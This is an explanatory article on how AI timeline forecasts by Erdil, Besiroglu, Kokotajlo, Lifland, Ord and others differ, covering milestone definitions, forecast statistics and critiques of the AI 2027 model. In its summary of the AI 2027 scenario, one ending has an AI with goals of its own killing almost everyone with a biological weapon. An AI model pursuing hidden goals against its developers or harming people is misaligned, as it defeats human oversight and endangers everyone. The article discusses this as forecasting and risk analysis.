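# Longer AI timeline forecasts from within the forecasting community, 2024 to 2026

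## What is being forecast, and by whom

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Researchers, companies and forecasting websites publish timelines for milestones that range from the automation of programming to the transformation of the whole economy. The most prominent timelines of the mid-2020s were short. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Some professional AI forecasters expected a longer wait. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that AI was about twenty years away from doing all the work that people can do from home. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, moved their dates later during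 2025.

Whether a government can wait to act on a forecast of "2045" depends on how likely the same forecaster thinks world-changing AI is by the end of 2035, and whether that probability is above or below, say, ten percent. A government that hears only the headline date may conclude that it can wait without knowing this probability. To interpret the date, readers need to know which statistic it is and which event it refers to.

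### A date is one point on a distribution

Hardly anyone who forecasts AI seriously claims to know the year. They spread their probability over many years, and the date in the headline is one way of summarising the spread. Take an invented forecaster who, at the start of 2027, divides 100 percentage points among the years in which some milestone might arrive:

| Year of arrival | Chance for each single year | Chance of arrival by the end of the row |
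|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1% | 1% |
| 2028 | 2% | 3% |
| 2029 | 3% | 6% |
| 2030 | 4% | 10% |
| 2031 | 5% | 15% |
| 2032 | 6% | 21% |
| 2033 | 5% | 26% |
| 2034 to 2035 | 4% | 34% |
| 2036 | 4% | 38% |
| 2037 to 2040 | 3% | 50% |
| 2041 to 2050 | 2% | 70% |
| 2051 to 2070 | 1% | 90% |
| After 2070, or never | 10% in all | |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2032. The forecaster gives it only a 6% chance and thinks the milestone is almost four times as likely to come after 2032 as by the end of that year. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is the end of 2040. The 10th percentile is the end of 2030 and the 90th is the end of 2070. The 80% interval runs between them, leaving a 20% chance of a date outside it. Forecasters rarely quote an average date, because the probability assigned to "never" has no date to average. So this person could truthfully answer "2032", "2040"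 or "some time between 2030 and 2070", and could add that the chance by the end of 2035 is 34%.

Real forecasts have the same gaps. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

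Mixing up these numbers has produced false news reports. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) listed articles in the Guardian, the Independent and other papers that had compared the group's old modal year with the output of its new model with median settings, and had reported the difference as a delay. The same comparison would make the invented forecaster above seem to have moved her forecast eight years later, even though she hadn't changed her mind. The group conceded that it had never displayed its old medians very prominently.

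### The forecasters

Epoch AI, which Besiroglu co-founded in 2022, is a nonprofit that studies what drives AI progress and forecasts its effects on the economy and society. In April 2025 he launched Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy" and is starting with white-collar work (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Fortune). Two Epoch researchers, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, joined him. The launch drew a lot of abuse from people who thought Epoch existed to keep AI safe, and one campaigner called Besiroglu a traitor. Because of the launch, the best-known case for a late date also comes from people with a commercial stake in automation, though it does not obviously help a founder to say that his product is twenty years from completion.

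*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) appeared in Epoch's newsletter in the same month. Erdil wrote that most people in AI, and "even many others at Epoch", expected the milestone much sooner than he did. His median of about 2045 was not Epoch's official forecast.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its forecasters include Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. They maintain a quantitative model of AI progress, and each adjusts its output by their own judgement. The group therefore publishes several personal forecasts, and a newspaper report of "the AI 2027 forecast" could mean any of them.

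Ord wrote *The Precipice*, a book on risks to humanity's survival. His essay on timelines was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. His main claim is that most people should hold a broad timeline rather than a short or long one.

Two other sources supply the views of groups. Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from the public and publishes the combined result. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people who consistently win forecasting tournaments and often beat specialists at predicting events in the specialists' own fields. That record has not always carried over to AI. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be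 developed?*, a page by campaigners against superhuman AI. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress in this case, though a single miss proves little about their other forecasts.

### Four milestones

These people are mostly not forecasting the same event. Four milestones account for nearly all of the dates in the dispute.

The least demanding milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would give up its human programmers rather than AI help with coding. A company could reach this point and still employ its engineers and find them useful. The milestone also covers only programming. AI research requires what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions,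 picking experiments and learning from the results, and an Automated Coder may have little of it. The group has a separate milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company forced to make the same kind of choice would give up its human researchers as well.

Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. It is roughly what many people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) provides a hypothetical test, in which the system is placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It counts as TED-AI if it could then fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. Because there may not be enough chips to automate all of those jobs at once, the system only has to be able to automate any tenth of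 them at the same time, using half of the country's AI computing power.

Erdil forecasts the full automation of remote work, meaning AI that can do everything people now do in jobs that can be done from home. By the estimate he uses, such jobs account for 46% of American wages. The ability required is close to that of TED-AI with the last 5% added, but Erdil's milestone also depends on adoption and computing power. He estimates his date partly from when AI revenue would match the pay of the world's remote workers, and partly from when there would be enough computing power to do all their work. Customers have to buy and install a system before it earns revenue, and manufacturers have to build the chips. A system could therefore pass the TED-AI test some years before Erdil's milestone arrives, even if he and the AI Futures Project agreed on every technical question.

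Transformative AI, unlike the other three, is defined by its effects. Ord uses the term for AI that brings changes on the scale of civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals that people did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to be badly disrupted. Other writers use the term for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, so a forecast that doesn't define it is ambiguous.

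Nobody disputes that an Automated Coder should arrive before TED-AI or along with it, since coding is one of the cognitive tasks that TED-AI must master. Forecasters disagree about how long the gap will be. Around the turn of 2026, Lifland's median was mid-2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI, a gap of two and a half years. A gap that short depends on automated coding speeding up AI research, so that the remaining abilities follow quickly. Erdil rejects this. He argues that real jobs, including a researcher's, are messy, so automating AI research should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. Ord raised a narrower doubt in an interview summarised as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He observed that coding may not be what holds AI research back, because someone still has to decide which experiments to run and spot the conceptual problems that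 matter.

Forecasters disagree about where transformative AI falls in the order of milestones. If automated research accelerates sharply inside a few companies, AI could become powerful enough to threaten human control while most offices still run much as they do today. Erdil expects the acceleration to come only after AI has automated much of the economy, which puts transformative AI near or after his remote-work milestone. Using his 2045 date for transformative AI therefore assumes that he is right about how the acceleration would start.

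Small changes in a question's wording can move a forecast date further than any of this. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that AI Futures Project cites, the median year was 2047 for unaided machines to outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations to become fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. At least some of the academics' dates seem to reflect the question more than any settled view of AI.

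Forecasts can also be conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures forecasters wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. They admitted that they had been unclear about this, and that some of them had been using a different assumption from the one their documents implied. Anyone who expects a deliberate slowdown has to lower the forecasters' probabilities before comparing them with an unconditional forecast.

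### Two meanings of "longer"

People use "longer timelines" to mean either a late median or a median that has moved later, wherever it started. Erdil is an example of the first. Kokotajlo is the standard example of the second. His median for AGI was 2027 from the end of 2022 until January 2025, and by January 2026 it had moved to December 2030.

A headline saying that a forecaster has "pushed back" a date gives the reader very little information about whether the date is late. Ord compares Kokotajlo's and Erdil's 2023 forecasts for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs with their later ones, and finds that Kokotajlo's distribution had shifted later and Erdil's earlier. Kokotajlo's date was still some fifteen years earlier than Erdil's.

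Revisions also do not last. The forecasters whose move to later dates made news at the start of 2026 had more than reversed it before the end of the year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

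The timelines that forecasters call "long" have become shorter. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, described this change in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" (*Rising Tide*, April 2025). Before ChatGPT, she recalled, people with "short" timelines thought that very advanced AI might come in as little as 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing, while people with "long" timelines replied that there was no sign of it within the next 30 years or so. By 2025, many people with long timelines were saying 10 to 20 years, as those with short timelines once had. Similarly, the average Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over one five-year window.

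Toner also mentions an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. The post needed to be that long because the claim was bold.

When *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that long timelines had shortened only among people in technology circles. Someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". One room of physicists is weak evidence, but Toner's claim does not apply to everyone, and Erdil makes a similar point about his own timelines. He notes that the economist William Nordhaus still thinks transformative AI may be more than a century away, and that a median of twenty years, which only people who forecast AI consider long,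 would seem aggressive to most people in the world.

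## The case for a twenty-year median from Erdil and Besiroglu

In an April 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had invested in Erdil and Besiroglu's new company, asked them when they expected a "drop-in remote worker", meaning AI that an employer could use in place of a person who works from home. Erdil said around 2045 for AI able to do literally everything such people do. Besiroglu was a little more bullish and told Patel to shade Erdil's prediction "by five years or by 20%". That puts his estimate at about 2040 or 2041, taking the 20% off a twenty-year wait.

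Patel titled the interview's opening chapter "AGI will take another 3 decades", and soon after hearing the 2045 date he asked why it would take another 30 years, but 2045 is twenty years from 2025. The thirty may have come from Erdil, who had been giving that figure a few months earlier. A mention of "30 years" next to these two names is better read as twenty.

In his April 2025 essay, Erdil gave a chance of around 30% that remote work would be fully automated within ten years, which is roughly how long he thought it would take if AI revenue kept growing at its recent pace. That period ends in spring 2035, so his chance of full automation by the end of 2035 is 30% or slightly more. Erdil is the standard example of a forecaster with long timelines, yet his estimate is about three times the 10% chance at which a government might start to worry.

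### Booking flights is not a job

When Patel said that the models were "almost there", Erdil replied that they couldn't yet book a flight properly. He expected them to manage it by the end of 2025 but said this would mean little, because nobody's job consists of booking flights. Patel thought some people's did. Erdil answered that travel agents book flights and hotels but spend only a small part of their working time on it, so automating it would leave most of the job in place and barely affect the economy.

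Erdil regards this as one of the main differences between himself and people who forecast earlier dates. He thinks they equate a job with its most visible task, and so conclude that AI can do the job once it can do that task. He had no figures on how travel agents spend their day, but most people can check the general point against their own work. An Epoch AI researcher did this in February 2026 in *How close is AI to taking my job*, splitting the job into tasks and trying AI on each. One task was to rebuild the interactive web page of an economic model. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code produced a page that worked but was full of factual errors and had parts missing. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of getting that task right at the first attempt by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027.

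Patel replied that everything else people do on a computer consists of things like booking a flight. Erdil compared this to saying that everything people do in the world consists of moving parts of their bodies. Each movement is simple, but putting them together is difficult.

The two disagree about whether "putting them together" is a further ability that AI lacks, or one that emerges on its own once AI is good enough at the pieces. In the second case, the number of tasks in a job hardly matters, since one system would learn all of them. Erdil's best evidence was a public experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude could have given a stuck human player decent advice about getting through Mount Moon, an early part of the game, but it didn't act on that knowledge when it played the game itself, and it got stuck there for 48 hours.

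That was one model in early 2025, and models have changed a good deal since. But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) still lists the gap between clean tasks and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

### Counting competences

Erdil and Besiroglu ask how many large abilities, or "competences", AI still lacks and how quickly AI has gained such abilities in the past, rather than trying to list every task in the economy.

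In Besiroglu's rough account, AI learned to play complex games such as Go and Dota between 2015 and 2020, then to use language in sophisticated ways, and then to reason abstractly, write code and perhaps do mathematics. Meanwhile, developers increased the computing power behind their largest training runs by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), starting from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By this count, AI gained a new competence about once every three years, or once every three orders of magnitude of computing power.

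He suggested several examples of capabilities that are still missing, without giving a total: coherence over very long tasks, the ability to act autonomously, and an understanding of sights and sounds as full as a person's. He also thinks the room for scaling is running out. Based on limits on energy and chip production, he expects perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude of scaling before data centres, power supply and chip factories take up a sizeable share of world output.

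Neither man carried the sum through to a date. Counting from 2025, it comes out like this:

| Competences still missing | If one arrives every three years | If each takes three orders of magnitude of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | Three needed, which the remaining scaling covers |
| 3 | 2034 | Nine needed, five or six more than remain |
| 7 | 2046 | Twenty-one needed, seventeen or eighteen more than remain |

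With Besiroglu's three examples, the calendar version gives 2034, within about a year of Lifland's median for TED-AI at the start of 2026. It would give Erdil's date only if AI were missing about seven competences. The compute version gives a much later date, because after the first new competence the rest must wait for chips to get cheaper or for the economy to grow. Besiroglu prefers the compute version, and that preference seems to explain most of the gap between 2034 and 2045. Compute grew by roughly an order of magnitude a year throughout the period he cites, so it is unclear from the three past competences whether they depended on compute or on years of research.

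The count also depends on how competences are divided. Besiroglu treated reasoning, coding and mathematics as one. Counting them separately would give five competences in the same period, or about one every two years. This would make no difference if the missing competences were divided just as finely, but there is no rule for how to divide them.

A month before the interview, Erdil himself had given a good reason to distrust such lists. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025. Anyone counting AI's missing abilities in 2016 would probably have counted the wrong ones, and a list drawn up in 2025 may be no better.

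Four of those five abilities also came from the same kind of system, the large language model. If one advance can supply several abilities at once, the wait is shorter than it would be if each needed its own advance. Besiroglu's own examples may be such a case, since an AI that could stay on track through a month-long project would already have most of what it needs to work unsupervised. If a single advance supplied all three of his examples, it would need about three orders of magnitude of scaling. That is within the scaling that remains, and developers would reach it before 2030 at the old pace.

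The list could equally be too short, because it can't include abilities that nobody has noticed. Erdil says that AI lacks many abilities that people never think about because every human has them. He even suggests that giving AI the competences of animals might be enough to produce AGI. Since the competence count could be wrong by an unknown amount in either direction, it is a decent argument for a wide spread of dates but a weak one for 2045 in particular.

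### The objection that reasoning was cheap

Patel challenged the argument by asking why the ability to act over long periods should take much more compute than the most recent competence, step-by-step reasoning. As far as he could tell, companies had taught language models to reason this way with only about 1% more compute, and turning a raw language model into ChatGPT had taken about as little. He also borrowed an idea from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks existing models are a kind of infant AGI that developers are holding back, for instance by training them only on text and telling them almost nothing about the task. Aschenbrenner calls removing such handicaps "unhobbling".

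Besiroglu replied that the last step required few resources only because of the work that came before it. A team trying to build a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of specialised chips, tens of trillions of words or word fragments of training data, and ways to make the model fast enough to practise on long problems. He said that in perhaps three or five years, autonomous action might look just as simple in hindsight, yet still have taken years of supporting inventions.

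This is a fair answer to the 1% figure, but he may have conceded more than he intended. If developers could solve autonomy in three to five years, they would have one of the three missing competences by about 2030, and the other two would have to account for most of the twenty years.

Patel pointed out that researchers in 2015 had nothing to build on, whereas their successors have language models. Erdil said that people could have made the same argument about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go from scratch. It impressed many people, but the approach didn't work very well when researchers tried it on mathematics and other subjects. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because AlphaZero played board games, while the language models of 2025 could already make a passable attempt at thousands of unrelated tasks. There was therefore more reason to expect their skills to carry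 over to new tasks.

Erdil gave a better reply, that reasoning was always likely to be one of the easier abilities to automate. Computers have long beaten people at arithmetic, formal logic and chess. Humans developed these skills recently, so evolution has had little time to improve them. AI researchers use the term Moravec's paradox for the pattern that such skills are easy for machines while things any toddler can do are hard. If reasoning fits this pattern, we could infer little from its automation about how hard autonomy would be to achieve.

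Erdil said that one could have predicted this, but his own record is mixed. In 2023 he guessed that an AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it took less than two. He underestimated the pace of progress even on the kind of ability he considers easy in his theory, though he could still be right about the hard kind.

### Why growth waits for broad automation

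Besiroglu dislikes the term "intelligence explosion" and compares it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power increased enormously, but the acceleration came from this combined with simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance and the movement of people to cities. He expects AI to work in the same way. He does not think a shortage of good reasoning is the main constraint on the world economy, so he believes a large supply of it would not transform the economy without new supply chains, complementary inventions in other industries and customers for the products.

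Besiroglu and Erdil expect AI to take over many kinds of work first, with some of the extra output going into chips, power and data centres. Wide use also produces data that developers can train on. ChatGPT already collects a little of this data when users choose the better of two answers. With more compute and data, developers build better AI, which takes over more work. Once this loop is running, they expect explosive growth. The interview discusses rates above 30% a year.

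Erdil and Besiroglu still expect far more from AI than sceptics do. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise output by only about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, Acemoglu starts from the finding that language models could affect about 20% of tasks in the United States. Companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. This would save about 30% of the labour cost of these tasks, and since labour is about half the total cost, 15% overall. The tasks would therefore become about 17.6% more productive, and 17.6% of 4.6% is 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's result. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better". However, it leaves out every task that AI cannot yet do, and he expects most of the gains to come from those. In the same essay, he estimates from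 the computing power of the human brain that human-level AI has at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2030.

Erdil expects explosive growth but not an early date for the automation of remote work. He thinks the feedback loop driving that growth will start only after AI has automated much of the economy, which is too late to bring that date forward by much. He also thinks a software-only singularity, in which AI speeds up its own development before then, is unlikely.

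Patel suggested a middle case, in which a company could build a desert city of robot factories that make more robot factories, while shops and restaurants elsewhere carried on as before. Erdil found this much more plausible than a software-only singularity. He doubted that one city would be enough, because chipmaking draws on materials and suppliers from all over the world. He agreed that the loop could in principle run on something much smaller than the world economy, but thought this would be less efficient than selling AI to everybody.

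That concession slightly weakens the argument. If broad automation comes first only because it is the efficient route, a government or company that cared more about speed than cost could take the narrow one. Erdil's order of events is a forecast of what people will find worth doing. He is also not very worried about regulation. He says people who expect governments to block the broad route are thinking of housing, nuclear power and supersonic flight, where the gains from deployment were much smaller.

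### What would change their minds

Besiroglu named several things that would make him expect full automation sooner. One is an AI that can download an arbitrary game from Steam, an online shop for computer games, and play it to the end. The game should have come out after the AI's training finished, so that the AI could not have read any tutorials. *Pokémon Red* would not qualify, because the internet is full of advice about it. To finish an unfamiliar game, an AI would have to watch the screen, plan and keep going for many hours, which would require most of the competences he thinks AI lacks.

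He would also change his mind if AI could use text, images and other media to complete tasks that take people a very long time, across work in general and not just in particular software environments.

Erdil's last test was OpenAI's revenue. He would "update quite a lot" if it reached about $500 billion, but $100 billion would not move him much because he already thought it fairly likely. Patel objected that a system people will pay $100 billion for must be accomplishing somebody's goals. Erdil answered that people pay trillions for oil, and that customers can find a product extremely useful even if it can't replace them.

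These are good tests because outsiders can check them, but Besiroglu attached no deadlines. An AI company with $500 billion of revenue in 2028 would be strong evidence against a date of 2040, while the same revenue in 2038 would be roughly what he predicted.

### How their dates have moved

An older version of the game test appears in *AI Timelines*, a written debate from 2023. Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, spent three hours discussing when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

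Erdil's forty-year estimate came from doubt about the method the other two used, which was to model how much compute AGI needs and when developers will have it. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would judge such a model to have captured most of what mattered. If it had, he said, he would end up agreeing with Cotra. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and fell back on the timescale he would give any technology that is possible but that nobody has a plan for. This gave his forecast a very long tail, with a one in three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years and a one in five chance that it would take more than 175. When Kokotajlo asked why the remaining engineering should take thirty years after 2030 rather than three or three hundred, Erdil admitted that he was essentially giving the betting odds he would accept on intuition.

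They also argued about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil thought Kokotajlo's forecast made very little allowance for it. Kokotajlo was willing to add about three years for unexpected trouble, but not to lengthen the whole forecast proportionally. He said that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that nobody looks at decades of steady progress in computer chips and halves the slope to allow for the planning fallacy. His argument works only if there is a trend that leads to AGI, and Erdil objected in 2025 that no such trend exists for the automation of jobs.

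Evidence of "transfer", the ability to quickly learn something very unlike one's training, would have changed Erdil's mind most. He said he would move substantially towards Cotra's dates if an AI that had practised only on other kinds of video game became decent at its first shooting game within about an hour of play. Like Erdil, Cotra thought AI would probably continue to lack this ability for some years, but she didn't think AI research required it. In her view, developers could train a system directly on AI research, and it would be good at that in the way a grizzly bear is good at catching salmon.

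Erdil had also expected that individual AI companies might be earning around $30 billion a year by 2033, and that the industry would be valuable without transforming the economy. By about the start of 2025 this looked too slow. In the comments under *AI Timelines*, a reader calculated that OpenAI's revenue would reach $30 billion in 2026 if it kept tripling, about three years after the debate rather than the ten Erdil had allowed. In a reply evidently written by Erdil, he cut his median from 40 years to 30. He had been off by a factor of two or three on revenue and mathematics, but he didn't cut his median by that much because he thought progress on long tasks and autonomy was still about where he had expected.

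The experience Cotra describes in the same comments gives some support to both sides. AI could do programming tasks of a few hours almost twice as soon as she had predicted, and she had shortened her timelines substantially. But she had also expected to have an assistant that could book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use, and she still didn't have one.

By April 2025 Erdil had moved his median another ten years earlier, and he does not explain why in his essay. It had gone from the early 2060s to 2045 in about a year and a half, even though "literally everything" is a slightly harder milestone than 99% of jobs. Ord pointed out this shift to earlier dates in Forethought's essay.

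FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the published medians of well-known forecasters and shows that Besiroglu, unlike Erdil, was an exception to the general move towards earlier dates between 2023 and 2025. The comparison is loose, since its author admits that the common definition of AGI is a stretch for some of the people on the chart. The author also notes that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. Erdil's two consecutive ten-year cuts therefore suggest, though only weakly, that he was slow to take in the evidence of those years.

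Kokotajlo, a philosopher who has ideas for AI experiments but cannot program them himself, once tried to turn the disagreement into a bet. He thought AI assistants would probably be able to do the engineering for most of these experiments within four years. According to Kokotajlo, Erdil thought they probably wouldn't be able to within fifteen.

In the 2023 debate, Kokotajlo sketched a six-stage route to superintelligence by late 2026 and asked the others how likely they would think AGI by 2027 was at each stage. Erdil started at 6% and said he would go to 30% at the fourth stage, when millions of people treat AI as a co-worker and researchers at the AI companies are claimed to get about twice as much done. In a later comment under *AI Timelines*, apparently from early 2026, Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached that stage a few months behind schedule, except that the models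 still didn't learn continuously from experience. The replies included doubts about whether his description was true of anyone but programmers. A commenter also pointed out that, if it was true, Erdil's 2023 answers committed him to a 30% chance of AGI within about two and a half years, but suspected that his real figure was lower. In April 2025, Erdil had given a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years. None of Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett seems to have published a new date in 2026.

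## Why the AI 2027 authors lengthened their model in December 2025

Erdil's date is late because he doubts that AI will soon be able to do whole jobs. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't share that doubt. They adopted later dates in 2025 mainly because they rebuilt the model behind *AI 2027*. The model's date for automated programming moved about five years later, and slower progress by actual AI systems explains a little over half a year of that change.

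### The story and its year

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month, and Lifland summarises the plot in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP. For the first year and a half, AI systems mainly get better at programming, and by early 2026 AI software improves 1.5 times as fast with their help as it would with people working alone. In early 2027 they come close to automating all of OpenBrain's coding, and China steals the company's model. About a year of self-accelerating research then takes OpenBrain from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the company ignores signs that its AI has goals of its own, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months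 and its AI is on humanity's side.

The authors chose 2027 for the scenario before they had a model. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began drafting in early 2024. He thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks, where it has to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. By publication in April 2025 his median was 2028, but he explained in the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that by then it was too late to rewrite the scenario to happen a year later. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. In a footnote on the front page, the authors wrote that the scenario showed "something like our mode", the single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later.

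### The first model and its critic

The team published a timeline model alongside the story to show why 2027 was plausible. The model forecast when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of the model's two versions extended a trend measured by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR collects programming and research tasks, finds or estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and gives AI systems the same tasks. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a person an hour. This version of the model started from a horizon of 15 minutes, doubled it every four and a half months, and calculated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder.

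Lifland and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic disagreed about how long a task AI would need to be able to complete. Lifland said ten years of human work, and Jurkovic said a month and a half. Lifland's figure is 80 times larger, or a little over six doublings. If the length of task AI can complete doubles at a steady rate, using his figure instead of Jurkovic's makes the forecast more than two years later.

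The shape of the growth curve mattered even more. Lifland put a 45% chance on exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time, 45% on "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% on growth slower than exponential.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a very long critique of all this. The main target was the superexponential curve. Its first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. Steps that shrink like this add up to a finite total, which is the length of the first step divided by the rate of shrinkage:

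4.5 months ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months the horizon has doubled infinitely many times, so it has passed any threshold, whether a month or a trillion years. This would be true even if today's horizon were a nanosecond. Another reader tested this by running the published code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in the middle of 2026.

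titotal didn't think the data could justify such an unusual curve. METR had measured only eleven models, and many curves pass near eleven points. titotal fitted two of them, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other reached a few months. Running the model backwards exposed another problem. The formula for how much AI helps AI research implied that progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the help was between 3% and 30%.

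The authors had shared a graph of the horizon trend as their prediction, but titotal also found that the model couldn't have produced it. Lifland checked and agreed that the graph was not representative.

The AI Futures Project replied in full in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), conceding that the backwards run had uncovered a bug that shifted the median date by about nine months. The team paid titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing all the problems they had raised, along with some smaller ones the team found itself, moved the median for the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

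Lifland did not give up the superexponential curve. He accepted that he had argued for it poorly, but said that on reflection he should have given it a probability higher than 45%.

titotal and the AI Futures Project also disagreed about whether such a model is worth having. titotal thought people should not base life decisions on a model with neither a strong theory nor a record of fitting data, and declined to offer an alternative model. The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid relying on some timeline, since someone deciding whether to go to law school has to guess what lawyers will be doing in ten years, even if they refuse to put a number on it. titotal recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The team agreed, but said that someone who spreads their uncertainty evenly over the next thousand years will plan very differently from someone who gives some weight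 to the dates AI companies expect.

The team is right about law school, but their reply doesn't refute titotal's point about the curve. If forecasters choose the curve and its steepness by intuition, and the date depends mostly on those two choices, then the model is mainly a careful statement of their intuitions, which is useful but provides little independent evidence for them.

### How the new model works

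At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model with the AI Futures Model. The new model's main coding milestone, the Automated Coder, is easier to reach than the old one, the superhuman coder. A superhuman coder had to match a company's programmers if there were 30 times as many of them, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. An Automated Coder, working without people, only has to get as much done as the company's human programmers would without AI.

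The model still starts from METR's time horizon, but the horizon now depends on effective compute rather than on the date. Effective compute is the computing power used to train the leading AI multiplied by the gains from better software. If a company trains its next AI with ten times the computing power and methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute rises twentyfold.

Lifland told AXRP that investment in chips and the number of researchers at companies such as Anthropic have been growing at rates that can't last. When this growth slows, each doubling of the horizon should take longer in calendar time, even if it takes the same amount of effective compute. AI help with research has the opposite effect, because better software also raises effective compute. A straight line through METR's graph leaves out both effects.

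The forecaster then chooses the time horizon at which an AI counts as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median was three years of human work at an 80% success rate, but he was far from sure, and wondered whether a horizon of one month might be enough or a hundred years might be needed.

Finally, the forecaster chooses the shape of the trend. Lifland now gives about a 90% probability to superexponential growth, with a wide range of possible strengths. In a weak version, each doubling needs 99% as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the last, which makes little difference over the relevant number of doublings. The model runs many times with different values for all these settings, and the distribution of results is the forecast.

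Lifland gives two arguments for expecting the trend to speed up. First, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must at some point become faster than exponential. Second, an AI must learn many separate skills to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but an AI that can already carry out a hundred-year project has nearly all the skills it needs for a five-hundred-year one.

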